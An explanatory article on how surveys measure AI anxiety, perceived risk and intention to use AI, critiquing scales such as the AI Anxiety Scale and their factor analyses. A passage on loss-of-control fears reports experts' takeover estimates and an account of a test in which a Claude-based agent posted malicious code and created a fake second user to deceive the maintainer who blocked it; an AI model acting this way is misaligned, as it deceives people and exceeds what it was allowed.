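# AI anxiety, perceived risk and willingness to use AI: what surveys find

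## What do AI anxiety, perceived risk and willingness to use mean, and how are they measured?

AI anxiety is fear or unease about artificial intelligence. People may be anxious about having to learn or use AI, or about what it could do to jobs and society. Since about 2019, psychologists and information-systems researchers have measured this anxiety with questionnaires, usually alongside questions about how risky and how useful people think AI is and whether they intend to use it. Much of this work has a practical motive. For example, Dingel, Kleine and colleagues (2024) pooled 17 studies in *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* because clinicians had been slow to take up AI tools that advise on diagnosis and treatment. A high score on an anxiety questionnaire indicates that a person is afraid, but not whether the fear is reasonable.

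Definitions of AI anxiety vary somewhat. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as fear arising from the challenges AI brings to one's own life. Dingel and colleagues describe it as an intuitive negative reaction to the technology, which may come from a fear of making mistakes. Read strictly, the German definition excludes fear for other people, but the German questionnaire includes statements about AI replacing people in general and about robots becoming autonomous. In practice, what a study measures depends on its questionnaire items rather than its stated definition.

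### Anxiety, risk, attitude and temperament

Perceived risk is a judgement about how likely harm from AI is and how bad it would be. Survey questions about it are worded differently from questions about anxiety. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a survey of Chinese middle-school students, includes the perceived-risk item "I believe that there could be negative consequences when using chatbots". Dingel and colleagues give "I feel apprehensive about using the system" as an example of an anxiety item. A person could agree with one statement and reject the other.

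An accountant may think that AI will probably eliminate many jobs in her profession and that a chatbot's error could cost a client a lot of money, yet feel calm about it and use a chatbot at work every day. She would score high on perceived risk, low on anxiety and high on willingness to use AI. A colleague may believe the tools are harmless but still feel tense whenever he has to open one. If a survey's only question were "Are you concerned about AI?", she might answer yes and he might answer no, and a researcher would wrongly guess that she is the one who avoids it.

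Attitude is another construct, and it is harder to keep separate. Psychologists use the word for a tendency to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably, so a person can have a negative attitude to AI (as wasteful, say, or unfair to artists) without fearing it. Krägeloh and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory*, aimed to build an attitude questionnaire that excluded anxiety. They gave 96 candidate statements to 604 adults in the United States and kept eight positive and eight negative ones. Scores on the two sets had a correlation (*r*) of −0.29. Correlations run from −1 to +1 and measure how closely two scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A person who sees much good in AI is therefore only slightly less likely than others to see much harm in it. Negative attitudes were almost unrelated to symptoms of general anxiety (*r* = 0.12).

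Even this questionnaire does not fully separate feelings from opinions. Two of its eight negative statements begin "I am afraid that", although Krägeloh and colleagues criticize an earlier attitude scale for including a statement about shivering with discomfort at AI's future uses. Part of the difficulty is that in ordinary English, "I am afraid that it will rain" expresses an expectation more than a fear. Someone who agrees that they are "afraid" AI will reduce human contact may be reporting a feeling, a forecast or disapproval, and researchers cannot tell which from the answer.

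Trait anxiety is a lasting disposition to see many kinds of situations as threatening. Researchers commonly measure it with the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, whose trait part has 20 statements rated from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. People's scores are fairly stable. *Structural Brain Predictors of Visual Attention Gradient Modulated by Trait Anxiety* (2026) cites correlations of 0.69 to 0.89 between two tests taken over two months. State anxiety is a temporary response to a particular situation. AI anxiety is only about AI, and a person who worries about health, money and flying may not have it.

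In the German survey of 3,270 adults, Hajek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between AI anxiety and general anxiety symptoms. People with more symptoms tended to be more anxious about AI, but the two scores shared about 12 percent of their variation (*r*², the square of the correlation), so most of the variation in AI anxiety has some other source. The comparison is imperfect because the general questionnaire measured symptoms rather than a disposition to be anxious.

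### From computer anxiety to AI anxiety

Questionnaires about fear of technology are older than the current interest in AI. Heinssen, Glass and Knight published a scale for computer anxiety in 1987, when personal computers were new to many workplaces. The University of Salford's *Computer Anxiety Rating Scale* page describes it as 19 items, each scored from 1 to 5, for a total between 19 and 95. Computer anxiety was largely a fear of operating the machine badly. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (2003), by Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, still included an item on the fear of losing a lot of information by hitting the wrong key.

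Robots raised a different kind of unease, because people would have to talk to them. Nomura and colleagues presented a Robot Anxiety Scale in 2006. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Robot Anxiety Scale (RAS)* (2024) entry, they defined robot anxiety as emotions of anxiety or fear "preventing individuals from interaction with robots" that can communicate in daily life. Because this definition includes avoidance, a finding that anxious people avoid robots is partly circular. To test whether fear leads to avoidance, researchers have to define fear, and write the survey items, without mentioning avoidance.

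The same group had a separate scale for negative attitudes to robots, which Nomura, Kanda and colleagues used in *Exploratory Investigation into Influence of Negative Attitudes toward Robots on Human-Robot Interaction* (2006). Thirty-eight Japanese students filled in the attitude scale and a measure of state anxiety, then entered a room alone to talk to Robovie, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. State anxiety just beforehand correlated strongly (0.67) with negative attitudes to dealing with robots, but hardly at all (0.06) with negative attitudes to robots' influence on society. Students with more negative attitudes to dealing with robots also took longer to start speaking. The sample is small, and several of the items about dealing with robots mention feeling nervous, which inflates the larger correlation. But the near-zero correlation suggests that nervousness about meeting a robot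 is separate from worry about how robots will affect society.

AI anxiety includes both fear of using the technology and fear of what it will do more widely. The best-known measure, the 21-item AI Anxiety Scale that Wang and Wang published in 2019, drew on earlier work on computer and robot anxiety and added fears about AI's wider effects. This breadth makes it harder to predict how anxiety will affect use. Someone afraid of pressing the wrong key can avoid the danger by not using a computer, but refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect someone afraid of losing a job to AI, who might reasonably decide to learn how it works.

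### Willingness to use and the acceptance models

Willingness to use AI is a stated intention, which researchers usually call behavioural intention. The standard items come from research on office software. Respondents rate how far they intend, predict and plan to use a system within a given number of months. Intention and actual use are different things, but they are often correlated. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989) reports a correlation of 0.63 between them at the end of a 14-week period.

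The theories behind these items are called acceptance models. In these models, beliefs about a technology lead to an intention to use it, and the intention leads to use. The oldest of the widely used ones is the Technology Acceptance Model, or TAM, which Davis introduced in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). Its two central beliefs are perceived usefulness, the belief that a system would improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it would take little effort. In the model, perceived ease of use also affects perceived usefulness, on the reasoning that people get more out of a tool they can operate without trouble.

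In 2003, Venkatesh and colleagues merged eight competing models, including TAM, into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). They renamed usefulness *performance expectancy* and ease of use *effort expectancy*. They also added *social influence*, the belief that people who matter to the respondent think he or she should use the system, and *facilitating conditions*, the belief that equipment and support are in place.

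| Model | What leads to intention | What leads to use |
|---|---|---|
| TAM | Perceived usefulness; perceived ease of use (which also leads to usefulness) | Intention |
| UTAUT | Performance expectancy; effort expectancy; social influence | Intention; facilitating conditions |

In UTAUT, the strength of the relationships between variables depends on gender, age, experience and whether use is voluntary. Some later researchers, including Dingel and colleagues, also test whether facilitating conditions predict intention.

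Neither diagram contains perceived risk, and neither has an arrow from anxiety to intention. UTAUT's developers considered anxiety and left it out. TAM3, a 2008 extension, does include computer anxiety, but places it earlier in the diagram, as an influence on how easy a system seems (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, *Technology Acceptance Model*, 2023). Researchers who study AI have therefore had to decide where anxiety belongs in the diagram, and their decisions differ.

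### How answers become a score

A typical item is a statement that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers then add or average the ratings. Before doing so, they reverse the ratings of statements that run in the opposite direction, such as one about feeling relaxed when talking with robots, so a 5 on a five-point scale becomes a 1. The AI Anxiety Scale has 21 items, so totals range from 21 to 147. The German average of 69.6 is 3.3 per item, a little below the neutral point of 4.

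An overall average for AI anxiety can hide differences between types of anxiety. The students in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) were fairly relaxed about learning AI but less relaxed about its effects. The items about learning averaged 3.09, including 2.79 for a statement that learning to interact with an AI product made them anxious and 3.26 for one about taking a course on how developers make such products. A statement about the fear that AI may make people lazier averaged 4.46.

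Before they trust a total, researchers check whether its items belong together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1 and rises when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. In its standardised form, for *k* items whose average correlation with one another is *r̄*,

α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*).

Hajek and colleagues treat an alpha of 0.7 as satisfactory and 0.9 as excellent, and their German scale reached 0.97. But alpha rises with the number of items as well as with how strongly they correlate. Five items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.83, while twenty-one items with an average correlation of only 0.3 give 0.90. A long questionnaire can therefore have an excellent alpha even if it covers several different fears. Nor can alpha be used to tell whether what the items have in common is fear.

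Researchers use factor analysis to work out how many things a questionnaire measures. They can't observe anxiety directly, so they treat it as a latent variable, something they infer from the pattern of answers. If people who fear learning AI tend to agree with all the items about learning, but their answers about jobs follow a different pattern, factor analysis will place the items in two groups, called factors or dimensions. *Exploratory* factor analysis derives the groups from the data, while *confirmatory* factor analysis checks how well groups the researcher specified in advance match the data.

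Each item has a loading on its factor, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the item and the latent variable. In the first round of data that Venkatesh and colleagues collected, the item about feeling apprehensive had a loading of 0.78 on anxiety, and the item about hitting the wrong key had a loading of 0.71. Squaring a loading gives the share of the item's variation that the factor accounts for, which is about 61 percent for the first item and 50 percent for the second. Many researchers want loadings of at least 0.70 because below that level, more than half of an item's variation comes from something other than the factor.

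The same data can be used to check whether two constructs are distinct. Among 215 employees who had just received training on a new system, anxiety correlated at −0.40 with attitude to using it and at −0.10 with performance expectancy. More anxious employees tended to like using the system less, but rated it nearly as useful as their colleagues did.

### How to read a structural equation model

Most studies of AI anxiety and use report a structural equation model, or SEM. This is a set of regressions among latent variables that a computer fits together, and that researchers draw as boxes or ovals joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a path coefficient. In standardised form, a coefficient of −0.40 from anxiety to usefulness means that people one standard deviation higher in anxiety are, on average, 0.40 standard deviations lower in perceived usefulness, other variables with arrows into usefulness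 being equal. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.)

An invented example with three variables shows how the coefficients combine. Suppose that anxiety lowers perceived usefulness by 0.40 and that usefulness raises intention by 0.60. Suppose also that a direct arrow from anxiety to intention has a coefficient of −0.05. The part of the association that runs through usefulness is the indirect effect, and multiplication along the route gives its size:

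- Indirect effect: −0.40 × 0.60 = −0.24
- Direct effect: −0.05
- Total effect: −0.24 + (−0.05) = −0.29

The total effect of anxiety on intention is −0.29, nearly six times as large as the direct effect, so a reader who looks only at the arrow from anxiety to intention will underestimate how much anxiety matters. The direct effect compares people who differ in anxiety but find AI equally useful. The total effect also takes into account that, because of their anxiety, these people tend to differ in how useful they find AI.

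Studies also report *R*², the share of the variation in an outcome that all its predictors together account for. In the example, usefulness and anxiety account for about 39 percent of the variation in intention. Usefulness alone would account for about 38 percent, so anxiety adds almost nothing to the prediction, even though its total effect is −0.29. A small gain in *R*² can therefore mean either that anxiety is irrelevant or that it works almost entirely through beliefs already in the model.

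Fit indices measure how closely a model reproduces the correlations in the data. CFI and TLI compare the model with one in which the variables are unrelated, and researchers usually want values above 0.90 or, more strictly, 0.95. RMSEA and SRMR measure the remaining mismatch, and values below about 0.08 are considered acceptable. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a survey of university music students, a four-factor model of the AI Anxiety Scale had a CFI of 0.918 and an RMSEA of 0.076, which meets the looser standards but not the strict ones.

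The researcher chooses the direction of the arrows before estimating the model, and a good fit does not show that the choice was right. In the invented example, three coefficients account for three correlations, so the diagram fits any data perfectly. The diagram would fit equally well with every arrow reversed, which would mean that people who do not intend to use AI come to see it as useless and then grow anxious about it.

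## How was the AI Anxiety Scale built, and what do its four dimensions contain?

Before psychologists began to measure AI anxiety, the phrase had a narrower meaning. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *AI Anxiety*, used it for the fear that AI will get out of control, which Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had recently expressed in public. In this four-page essay, which contains no data, they argue that much of the fear comes from misunderstanding what AI is, and they trace the misunderstanding to three sources. Wang and Wang later named a dimension of the AI Anxiety Scale (AIAS) after one of these sources, "sociotechnical blindness".

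### Johnson and Verdicchio's argument

Sociotechnical blindness is the error of picturing AI without the people who build it, run it and make sense of its output. Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish an AI program, which is lines of code, from an AI system, which is the code together with its setting. A trading program, for example, moves money only as part of a stock exchange, with companies behind the shares and people who want to make a profit. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that plans in secret and then strikes against humanity. Johnson and Verdicchio object that such scenarios leave out the people who maintain the machines and institutions an AI needs. They compare this to imagining that bots could keep a global stock exchange going after the investors and companies had disappeared.

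Johnson and Verdicchio also blame confusion about the word "autonomy". An autonomous person can choose how to act, which is why societies expect people to obey laws. Engineers may call a program autonomous merely because its programmer cannot predict its exact output, or because it steers a robot vacuum cleaner around a flat. Non-experts who hear the word may then credit machines with free will and interests of their own. One of the essay's examples is Omohundro's thought experiment about a chess-playing robot that kills to stop people from unplugging it. Johnson and Verdicchio respond that someone would have had to give the robot an arm, sensors and software capable of using a weapon. They concede that nobody has refuted computationalism, the view that human thought is a kind of computation.

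The remaining source is a mistaken view of how technology develops. People who fear a superintelligent AI tend to picture the outcome without the steps that lead to it. Someone would first have to decide what research to fund, what to build and where to install it, so no outcome follows from the nature of computing alone.

Johnson and Verdicchio think people should still worry, but about those who invest in AI, choose where to install it and judge whether it has been tested adequately. They write that careless decisions could let AI out of human control, and that switching it off would do more harm the more society depended on it. They add that people's interests differ, so AI is likely to serve some groups and not others.

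### Is fear of losing control a mistake?

Experts on AI disagree about whether fear of runaway AI is a misconception, so a questionnaire can't simply treat it as one.

Critics could more easily accuse Hawking of not knowing how AI works than Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, or Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Hinton and Christiano both spoke in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton conceded that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him putting that risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. About a week later, he said the risk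 over the next year alone was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

Someone can fear losing control of AI and still recognize the role people play. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano expects that an AI working against a government would recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. His remedy is for developers to slow down, which is the kind of human decision Johnson and Verdicchio want people to watch.

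He also described a case that complicates the question about the knife. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human who maintained the code got in the way, the agent created a second one to pose as an ordinary user and support the request. People had given the first agent its task and internet access, but by Christiano's account it came up with the deception itself.

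Other experts find such fears far-fetched. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an earlier international report, according to which some experts consider loss of control within several years implausible and others consider it likely. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but called the likelihood and timing of the risk uncertain. Because experts disagree so widely, anyone who designs a questionnaire that scores the fear as an error is taking a side.

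### From 59 statements to 21

To measure AI anxiety, Wang and Wang began with 59 candidate statements, which reviewers cut to 50. In an online survey, they put these to 301 people in Taiwan, of whom 65 percent were male and 39 percent were students. People who dislike computers are probably less likely to answer an online survey, so the sample may have missed some of the most anxious people.

After analysing the answers, the scale's developers removed two more statements and then another 27. Researchers usually drop a statement at this stage if it correlates weakly with the rest, or if it loads strongly on several factors or on none.

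Wang and Wang found the dimensions with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of the variation in the answers as possible, then another that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Four components accounted for 79.6 percent of the variation in the final 21 items. This high figure overstates how well the scale fits the answers, because Wang and Wang had already removed the items that fitted badly and used the same 301 people to choose the items and evaluate the result. Principal components analysis also includes all the variation in each item, even random error, whereas factor analysis in the strict sense models only the variation the items share, so loadings from principal components tend to be higher than those from factor analysis.

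The initial components are hard to interpret because many items load on more than one, so researchers rotate them. If the items are points in space and the components are axes, rotation turns the axes until each passes close to a cluster of points. Wang and Wang used varimax rotation, which keeps the axes at right angles and so treats the dimensions as uncorrelated.

But scores on the four dimensions correlate at between 0.49 and 0.73, so any two share between 24 and 53 percent of their variation. An oblique rotation, which allows the dimensions to correlate, would have suited these data better. Keeping the axes at right angles may also have affected which statements survived, because a statement that reflects two related fears then tends to load on both, which makes it a candidate for deletion. Wang and Wang may have lost statements that connect, say, the fear of losing control of AI with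 the fear that it will replace people. If so, the four dimensions look more separate on the questionnaire than they are in people's minds.

Wang and Wang did not run a confirmatory factor analysis on a new group of people. Later researchers have done so with the full scale, as in *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, and with shorter versions. One shorter version, the Turkish adaptation in *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety (AIA) Scale* (2021), kept the four dimensions but only 16 of the statements.

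Wang and Wang also did not give the questionnaire to the same people twice, so it is unclear whether a high score reflects a lasting fear or a temporary reaction to alarming news. The criterion they used to check the scale's validity came from the same questionnaire. Respondents who tend to choose high ratings whatever the question will score high on both the scale and the criterion, which raises the correlation between them. The same problem affects the link that Wang and Wang found between anxiety and motivation to learn.

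Despite these gaps, researchers have used the scale in enough different groups that its reliability across studies is now the subject of a paper, *Reliability generalization of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (Yıldırım, Gündüz and Şahin, 2026).

### What the 21 statements ask

Cronbach's alpha for the whole scale was 0.964, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between items by the formula in the previous section. The table gives the alphas for the four dimensions, as *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* cites them from the original study, and the average correlations they imply.

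| Dimension | Items | What the items are about | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use and understand AI; keeping up with it | 0.974 | 0.82 |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI replacing people; dependence, laziness and lost reasoning skills | 0.917 | 0.65 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse, unspecified problems, loss of control, robot autonomy | 0.917 | 0.73 |
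| AI configuration | 3 | Finding humanoid AI frightening | 0.961 | 0.89 |

The learning items are the closest to the older idea of computer anxiety. Respondents report whether they feel anxious about learning an AI product's functions, reading its manual or taking a class on how developers make such products. The items have an average correlation of 0.82, so they are nearly interchangeable, and the questionnaire could probably include fewer of them. One item differs from the others because it is about being unable to keep up with advances in AI, a worry that could give people a reason to learn.

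The three AI configuration items are nearly the same question. Respondents say whether they find humanoid AI, such as humanoid robots, scary, whether they find it intimidating, and whether it scares them for reasons they can't explain. "Configuration" evidently refers to AI's human-like form, and none of the items is about software without a body. The scale dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but finds humanoid robots creepy will get a high score on this dimension, so in a study of chatbot use, the score may have little to do with how people feel about chatbots.

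The wording of the items may also have helped create the dimensions. The learning items contain the phrase "makes me anxious", while the items on job replacement and sociotechnical blindness begin "I am afraid that". People tend to answer similarly worded statements in similar ways, so phrasing could explain some of the distance between the learning items and the others. A researcher could check this by giving all the items the same opening and repeating the analysis.

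The dimensions differ in length, so they count differently towards the total. Learning supplies 8 of the 21 items, or 38 percent of the possible points, while sociotechnical blindness supplies only 19 percent. A respondent who rates all eight learning items 7 and everything else 1 has a total of 69, almost exactly the average in the German survey. Another respondent, terrified that AI will escape human control or fall into the wrong hands, rates the four sociotechnical blindness items 7 and everything else 1. His total is 45, far enough below that average to make him seem less anxious about AI than most people.

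### Do the labels fit?

Only three of the six job replacement items are about replacement, namely AI replacing humans, humanoid robots taking people's jobs, and AI replacing someone's job. The other three are about people becoming dependent on AI, becoming lazier, and losing some of their reasoning skills through using it. People can have one set of fears without the other. A retired teacher who worries that pupils will stop thinking for themselves might rate the dependence, laziness and reasoning items 7 and the replacement items 1. A translator who fears only for her livelihood might give the opposite ratings. Both would average 4 on the dimension, so a researcher who used the score to measure job insecurity would see no difference between them.

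The items do correlate, at about 0.65 on average, so people in Wang and Wang's sample who had one of these fears tended to have the other. This may be because both fears are about AI taking over something people now do for themselves, whether paid work or thinking. The label "job replacement" is too narrow for that idea, though "replacement" would describe it reasonably well.

The name "sociotechnical blindness" fits its items less well. Johnson and Verdicchio used it for an error of reasoning, but the four items under that name are about fears. Two of them, on AI getting out of control and on robots becoming autonomous, describe the kind of outcome that worried the people Johnson and Verdicchio criticized. However, a respondent can agree with these items without forgetting the role humans play. She may fear that AI will get out of control because she expects companies to release it before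 they have tested it properly.

Another item is about the misuse of AI, and someone who fears misuse is thinking about the people who would misuse it. The remaining item, about various problems that AI might bring, is so general that almost any critic of AI could agree with it, including Johnson and Verdicchio. Their conclusion makes much the same points about people misusing AI and inadequately bounded AI getting out of control, so they could agree with those items too and might get a high score for the error they named.

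Later researchers have often described the dimensions by their labels instead of their items. None of the four items for sociotechnical blindness tests what a respondent knows, but *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, which pools results from several studies, describes the dimension as people's lack of knowledge about AI applications. *Digital Self-Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, describes it as an inability to understand AI's inner workings, and *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* calls it "socio-technical illiteracy". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of oncology nurses, it covers "misconceptions" about AI's autonomy and malfunction.

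Papers have also misdescribed AI configuration, which is about finding robots scary. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* presents it as anxiety about operating, configuring and maintaining AI systems, a natural guess from the name. The study of nursing students and burnout describes it as concern about AI failing or malfunctioning, and assigns it four items and sociotechnical blindness three, the reverse of the original scale. The survey of music students describes the two dimensions more accurately, as anxiety about "perceived sociotechnical risks" and about interaction with human-like AI.

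These descriptions affect which response to a high score seems appropriate. A hospital that interpreted its nurses' high scores on sociotechnical blindness as ignorance might send them on a course about how AI works. If the course also covered how people misuse AI, the nurses' scores could rise even though they had learned more.

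## Do other studies find the same dimensions?

Other studies find only some of the same dimensions. The main alternative to the AI Anxiety Scale (AIAS) also has dimensions for learning and job replacement, but its other dimensions differ, and other questionnaires have between one and nine dimensions. The results vary partly because the questionnaires ask different questions, and factor analysis can only group the items that were included. They also vary because of choices researchers make during the analysis.

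### Eight anxieties and four routes

Li and Huang (2020), in *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory*, began with a theory of how people come to fear things, which combines an older account of learned fears with the idea that some fears are unlearned. They use it to sort eight anxieties about AI into four pairs, one for each way a fear can arise.

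| Route | How the fear arises | Anxieties |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Bad experiences of one's own with AI | Privacy violation; biased behaviour |
| Vicarious exposure | Seeing other people's bad experiences | Job replacement; learning |
| Transmission of information and instruction | News, films and other accounts | Existential risk; ethics violation |
| Innate fear | Fear of the unknown | Artificial consciousness; lack of transparency |

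They tested the scheme on 494 completed questionnaires. A confirmatory factor analysis supported the eight factors. They then ran a second-order analysis, which treats the factors as items, and found that four broader factors could account for the correlations among the eight.

This supports the pairs but provides little evidence for the routes. Worry about privacy and worry about bias may go together because both are about what AI does with people's data, whatever first caused them. When researchers ask people how an ordinary fear began, people with the same fear give different answers. In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears* cites a study of fear of dogs in which half the participants reported a conditioning event, and a study of 50 people afraid of heights in which only 18 percent attributed their fear to conditioning.

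Fears of AI probably vary in the same way. Few people ever find out that an algorithm has treated them unfairly, so many who fear biased AI must have got the fear from the news. A translator may fear for her job because she saw a colleague lose his, or because she read a forecast. *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, a preprint, examines whether vicarious exposure can produce job replacement anxiety. It uses narratives as the exposure, but reading a narrative could equally count as receiving information.

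The eight anxieties are still useful as a list of fears because they include privacy, bias and lack of transparency, which the AIAS has no dimensions for. Someone who worries only about what a company's AI does with her medical records could get a low AIAS score. The AIAS does have a dimension for humanoid robots, which Li and Huang's list lacks.

### Four factors or seven in Bosnia and Herzegovina

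Fejzić, Ibrahimspahić Čustović and Marković (2025), in *Examining the Factor Structure of the AI Anxiety Questionnaire*, translated Li and Huang's 23 items and gave them to 319 adults in Bosnia and Herzegovina. They recruited participants online and asked them to share the link with acquaintances. They first used a common rule of thumb, keeping every component that accounted for at least as much variation as a single item, and got four factors. One factor combined an item about superintelligent AI causing human extinction with an item about not knowing which part of an AI system had made a mistake.

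Fejzić and colleagues found these groups hard to interpret, so they repeated the analysis with the number of factors fixed at eight. Six of Li and Huang's anxieties reappeared. Most of the items on existential risk and ethics merged into one factor, and the extinction item was alone on another. They dropped that item, which left seven factors and 22 items.

The researchers had asked the software for eight factors, so finding seven is weaker evidence of replication than it seems. The seven-factor model fitted the data only roughly, with an RMSEA of 0.096, above the usual limit of 0.08. One item had a loading of 1.06, which would mean that the factor accounted for 112 percent of the item's variation. Fejzić and colleagues suggest that the items on transparency are too similar to one another. The first factor accounted for 50 percent of the variation in the answers and the next for only 8 percent,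 so one broad anxiety with a few small clusters inside it might describe these data about as well as seven factors.

Fejzić and colleagues think Bosnians may understand the items differently from Chinese respondents, for whom AI is a bigger part of daily life. The difference could also come from the method, because Li and Huang checked a structure they had specified beforehand, whereas the first Bosnian analysis derived the number of factors from the data. The Bosnian procedure might have produced fewer than eight factors in China too.

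A safer approach is to find the factors in one group of people and test them in another. Dolarević, Spahić and colleagues did this with a scale of attitudes to ChatGPT. They found three factors (usage, concern and usefulness) in the answers of 160 people, and the same model fitted the answers of 331 others acceptably (CFI = 0.95, RMSEA = 0.07).

### Is willingness to learn an anxiety?

Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, also divided their sample of 1,151 people in Türkiye, using 806 to look for factors and 345 to test those factors. Their 63 items came from several earlier questionnaires and fell into nine dimensions, with a good fit (CFI 0.943, RMSEA 0.045). Seven of the nine are recognizably worries: general AI anxiety, anxiety about interacting with AI, technophobia, "technoparanoia" (mainly about surveillance), fear of an AI revolt, job replacement anxiety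 and sociotechnical blindness.

The other two are technology self-efficacy and AI learning orientation. A sample item for self-efficacy is "I am confident in using technology to solve problems", and one for learning orientation is "I am willing to learn more about AI technologies". Neither describes an anxiety. Confidence may reduce fear, and fear may prompt people to learn, but researchers can only study these links if they measure the two separately. The good fit shows only that the items form nine clusters, not that all nine measure anxiety. If Uğur and Dursun had added five questions on an unrelated topic, those would probably have formed a tenth cluster.

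Learning orientation had the highest average of the nine dimensions, 4.03 out of 5, which means that respondents in Türkiye said they were keen to learn about AI. A reader who took this dimension for a form of anxiety would wrongly conclude that learning about AI was what they feared most. The mistake is easy to make because Uğur and Dursun credit the dimension's eight items to Wang and Wang, whose own eight learning items are about feeling anxious.

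Learning orientation also had a correlation of 0.609 with general AI anxiety, so people more willing to learn tended to be more anxious. But its coefficient was −0.17 in a regression that included the other psychological variables. Uğur and Dursun take this to mean that among people who see equal risk in AI, those more willing to learn are less anxious. The sign can reverse like this only when predictors overlap a good deal. By Uğur and Dursun's own figures, no predictor shares more than 20 percent of its variation with the others, which is too little to turn 0.609 into −0.17, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong.

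The reported degrees of freedom also raise doubts about the factor analysis. The preliminary test of whether the items correlate enough to analyse should have one degree of freedom for each pair of items. The questionnaire's 63 items form 1,953 pairs, but the reported test has 190 degrees of freedom, the correct number for 20 items. Until someone repeats the analysis, the nine dimensions are better treated as a list of topics the questionnaire covers than as a finding about how AI anxiety divides.

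### Dividing threats by what AI does

All these lists sort fears by the harm people expect, but *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) sorts them by what the AI does. The researchers asked 891 people how threatening they found AI that recognizes things, predicts, recommends or makes decisions. The 12 items can be adapted to different fields, and the researchers used them for lending, job recruitment and medical treatment. The scale comes closer to measuring perceived risk than anxiety. To measure fear itself, they added separate questions about how afraid, frightened and anxious people felt.

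Researchers in China translated the scale and found a single factor rather than a separate one for each of the four functions. They found it in the answers of 654 adults and then tested it on 1,483 others. They suggest that Chinese respondents may think more holistically than Western ones, or may not yet distinguish between AI's functions. A more mundane explanation is that the items are so alike that people stop noticing the differences. Two of the items on lending, for example, differ only in whether the AI "detects" or "records" a borrower's creditworthiness. The single factor also didn't fit the answers very well. The CFI was 0.93 or 0.94, but the RMSEA was about 0.12 in all three fields.

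Zhan, Molina and colleagues (2024), in *What is There to Fear?*, connect the two approaches. They relate fears, such as fear of artificial consciousness and fear of job replacement, to AI's "affordances", meaning what a technology lets people do. The approach makes sense because one person can feel differently about different systems. A doctor might be calm about AI that marks a shadow on a scan but alarmed by AI that decides which patients to treat. To answer an item about "AI" in general, she has to pick one of these systems to think about or average the two.

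### Why a high alpha doesn't show that dimensions are real

Developers of these scales often cite Cronbach's alpha as a sign of quality, and the AIAS does very well by this measure. Yıldırım and colleagues pooled 15 studies of the original version, with 4,975 people, and got an alpha of 0.949. For the shorter Turkish version, the alpha was 0.878 across ten studies with 3,407 people. Alphas for the original differed by country and field of study but were generally high.

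But a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if it measures two unrelated fears. For example, a questionnaire might have ten items about fear of AI and ten about fear of spiders. If the items correlate at 0.6 within each set and not at all between sets, the average correlation across all pairs is 0.28, and alpha for the 20 items is 0.89. Uğur and Dursun's 63-item questionnaire also had a high overall alpha, 0.931, even though its items include statements of confidence and eagerness to learn as well as fear.

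A high alpha for one dimension doesn't show that the dimension is separate from the others, either. The pooled AIAS figure implies an average correlation of 0.47 between items. If every pair of items correlated at exactly that level, the scale would have only one dimension, but any seven items would still have an alpha of 0.86, and a researcher could present them as a reliable subscale.

Juranek and Pochwatko (2026), in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, found the first of these problems in Poland when they translated the ATTARI-12, a 12-item questionnaire meant to give one score for attitude to AI. Among 332 people, alpha was 0.94, but a model with a single factor fitted badly (CFI 0.84, RMSEA 0.16). The model that fitted had a general factor plus four smaller ones, for thoughts, feelings, behaviour and negative wording (CFI 0.994, RMSEA 0.040).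 The developers of the original scale had also found that one factor was not enough.

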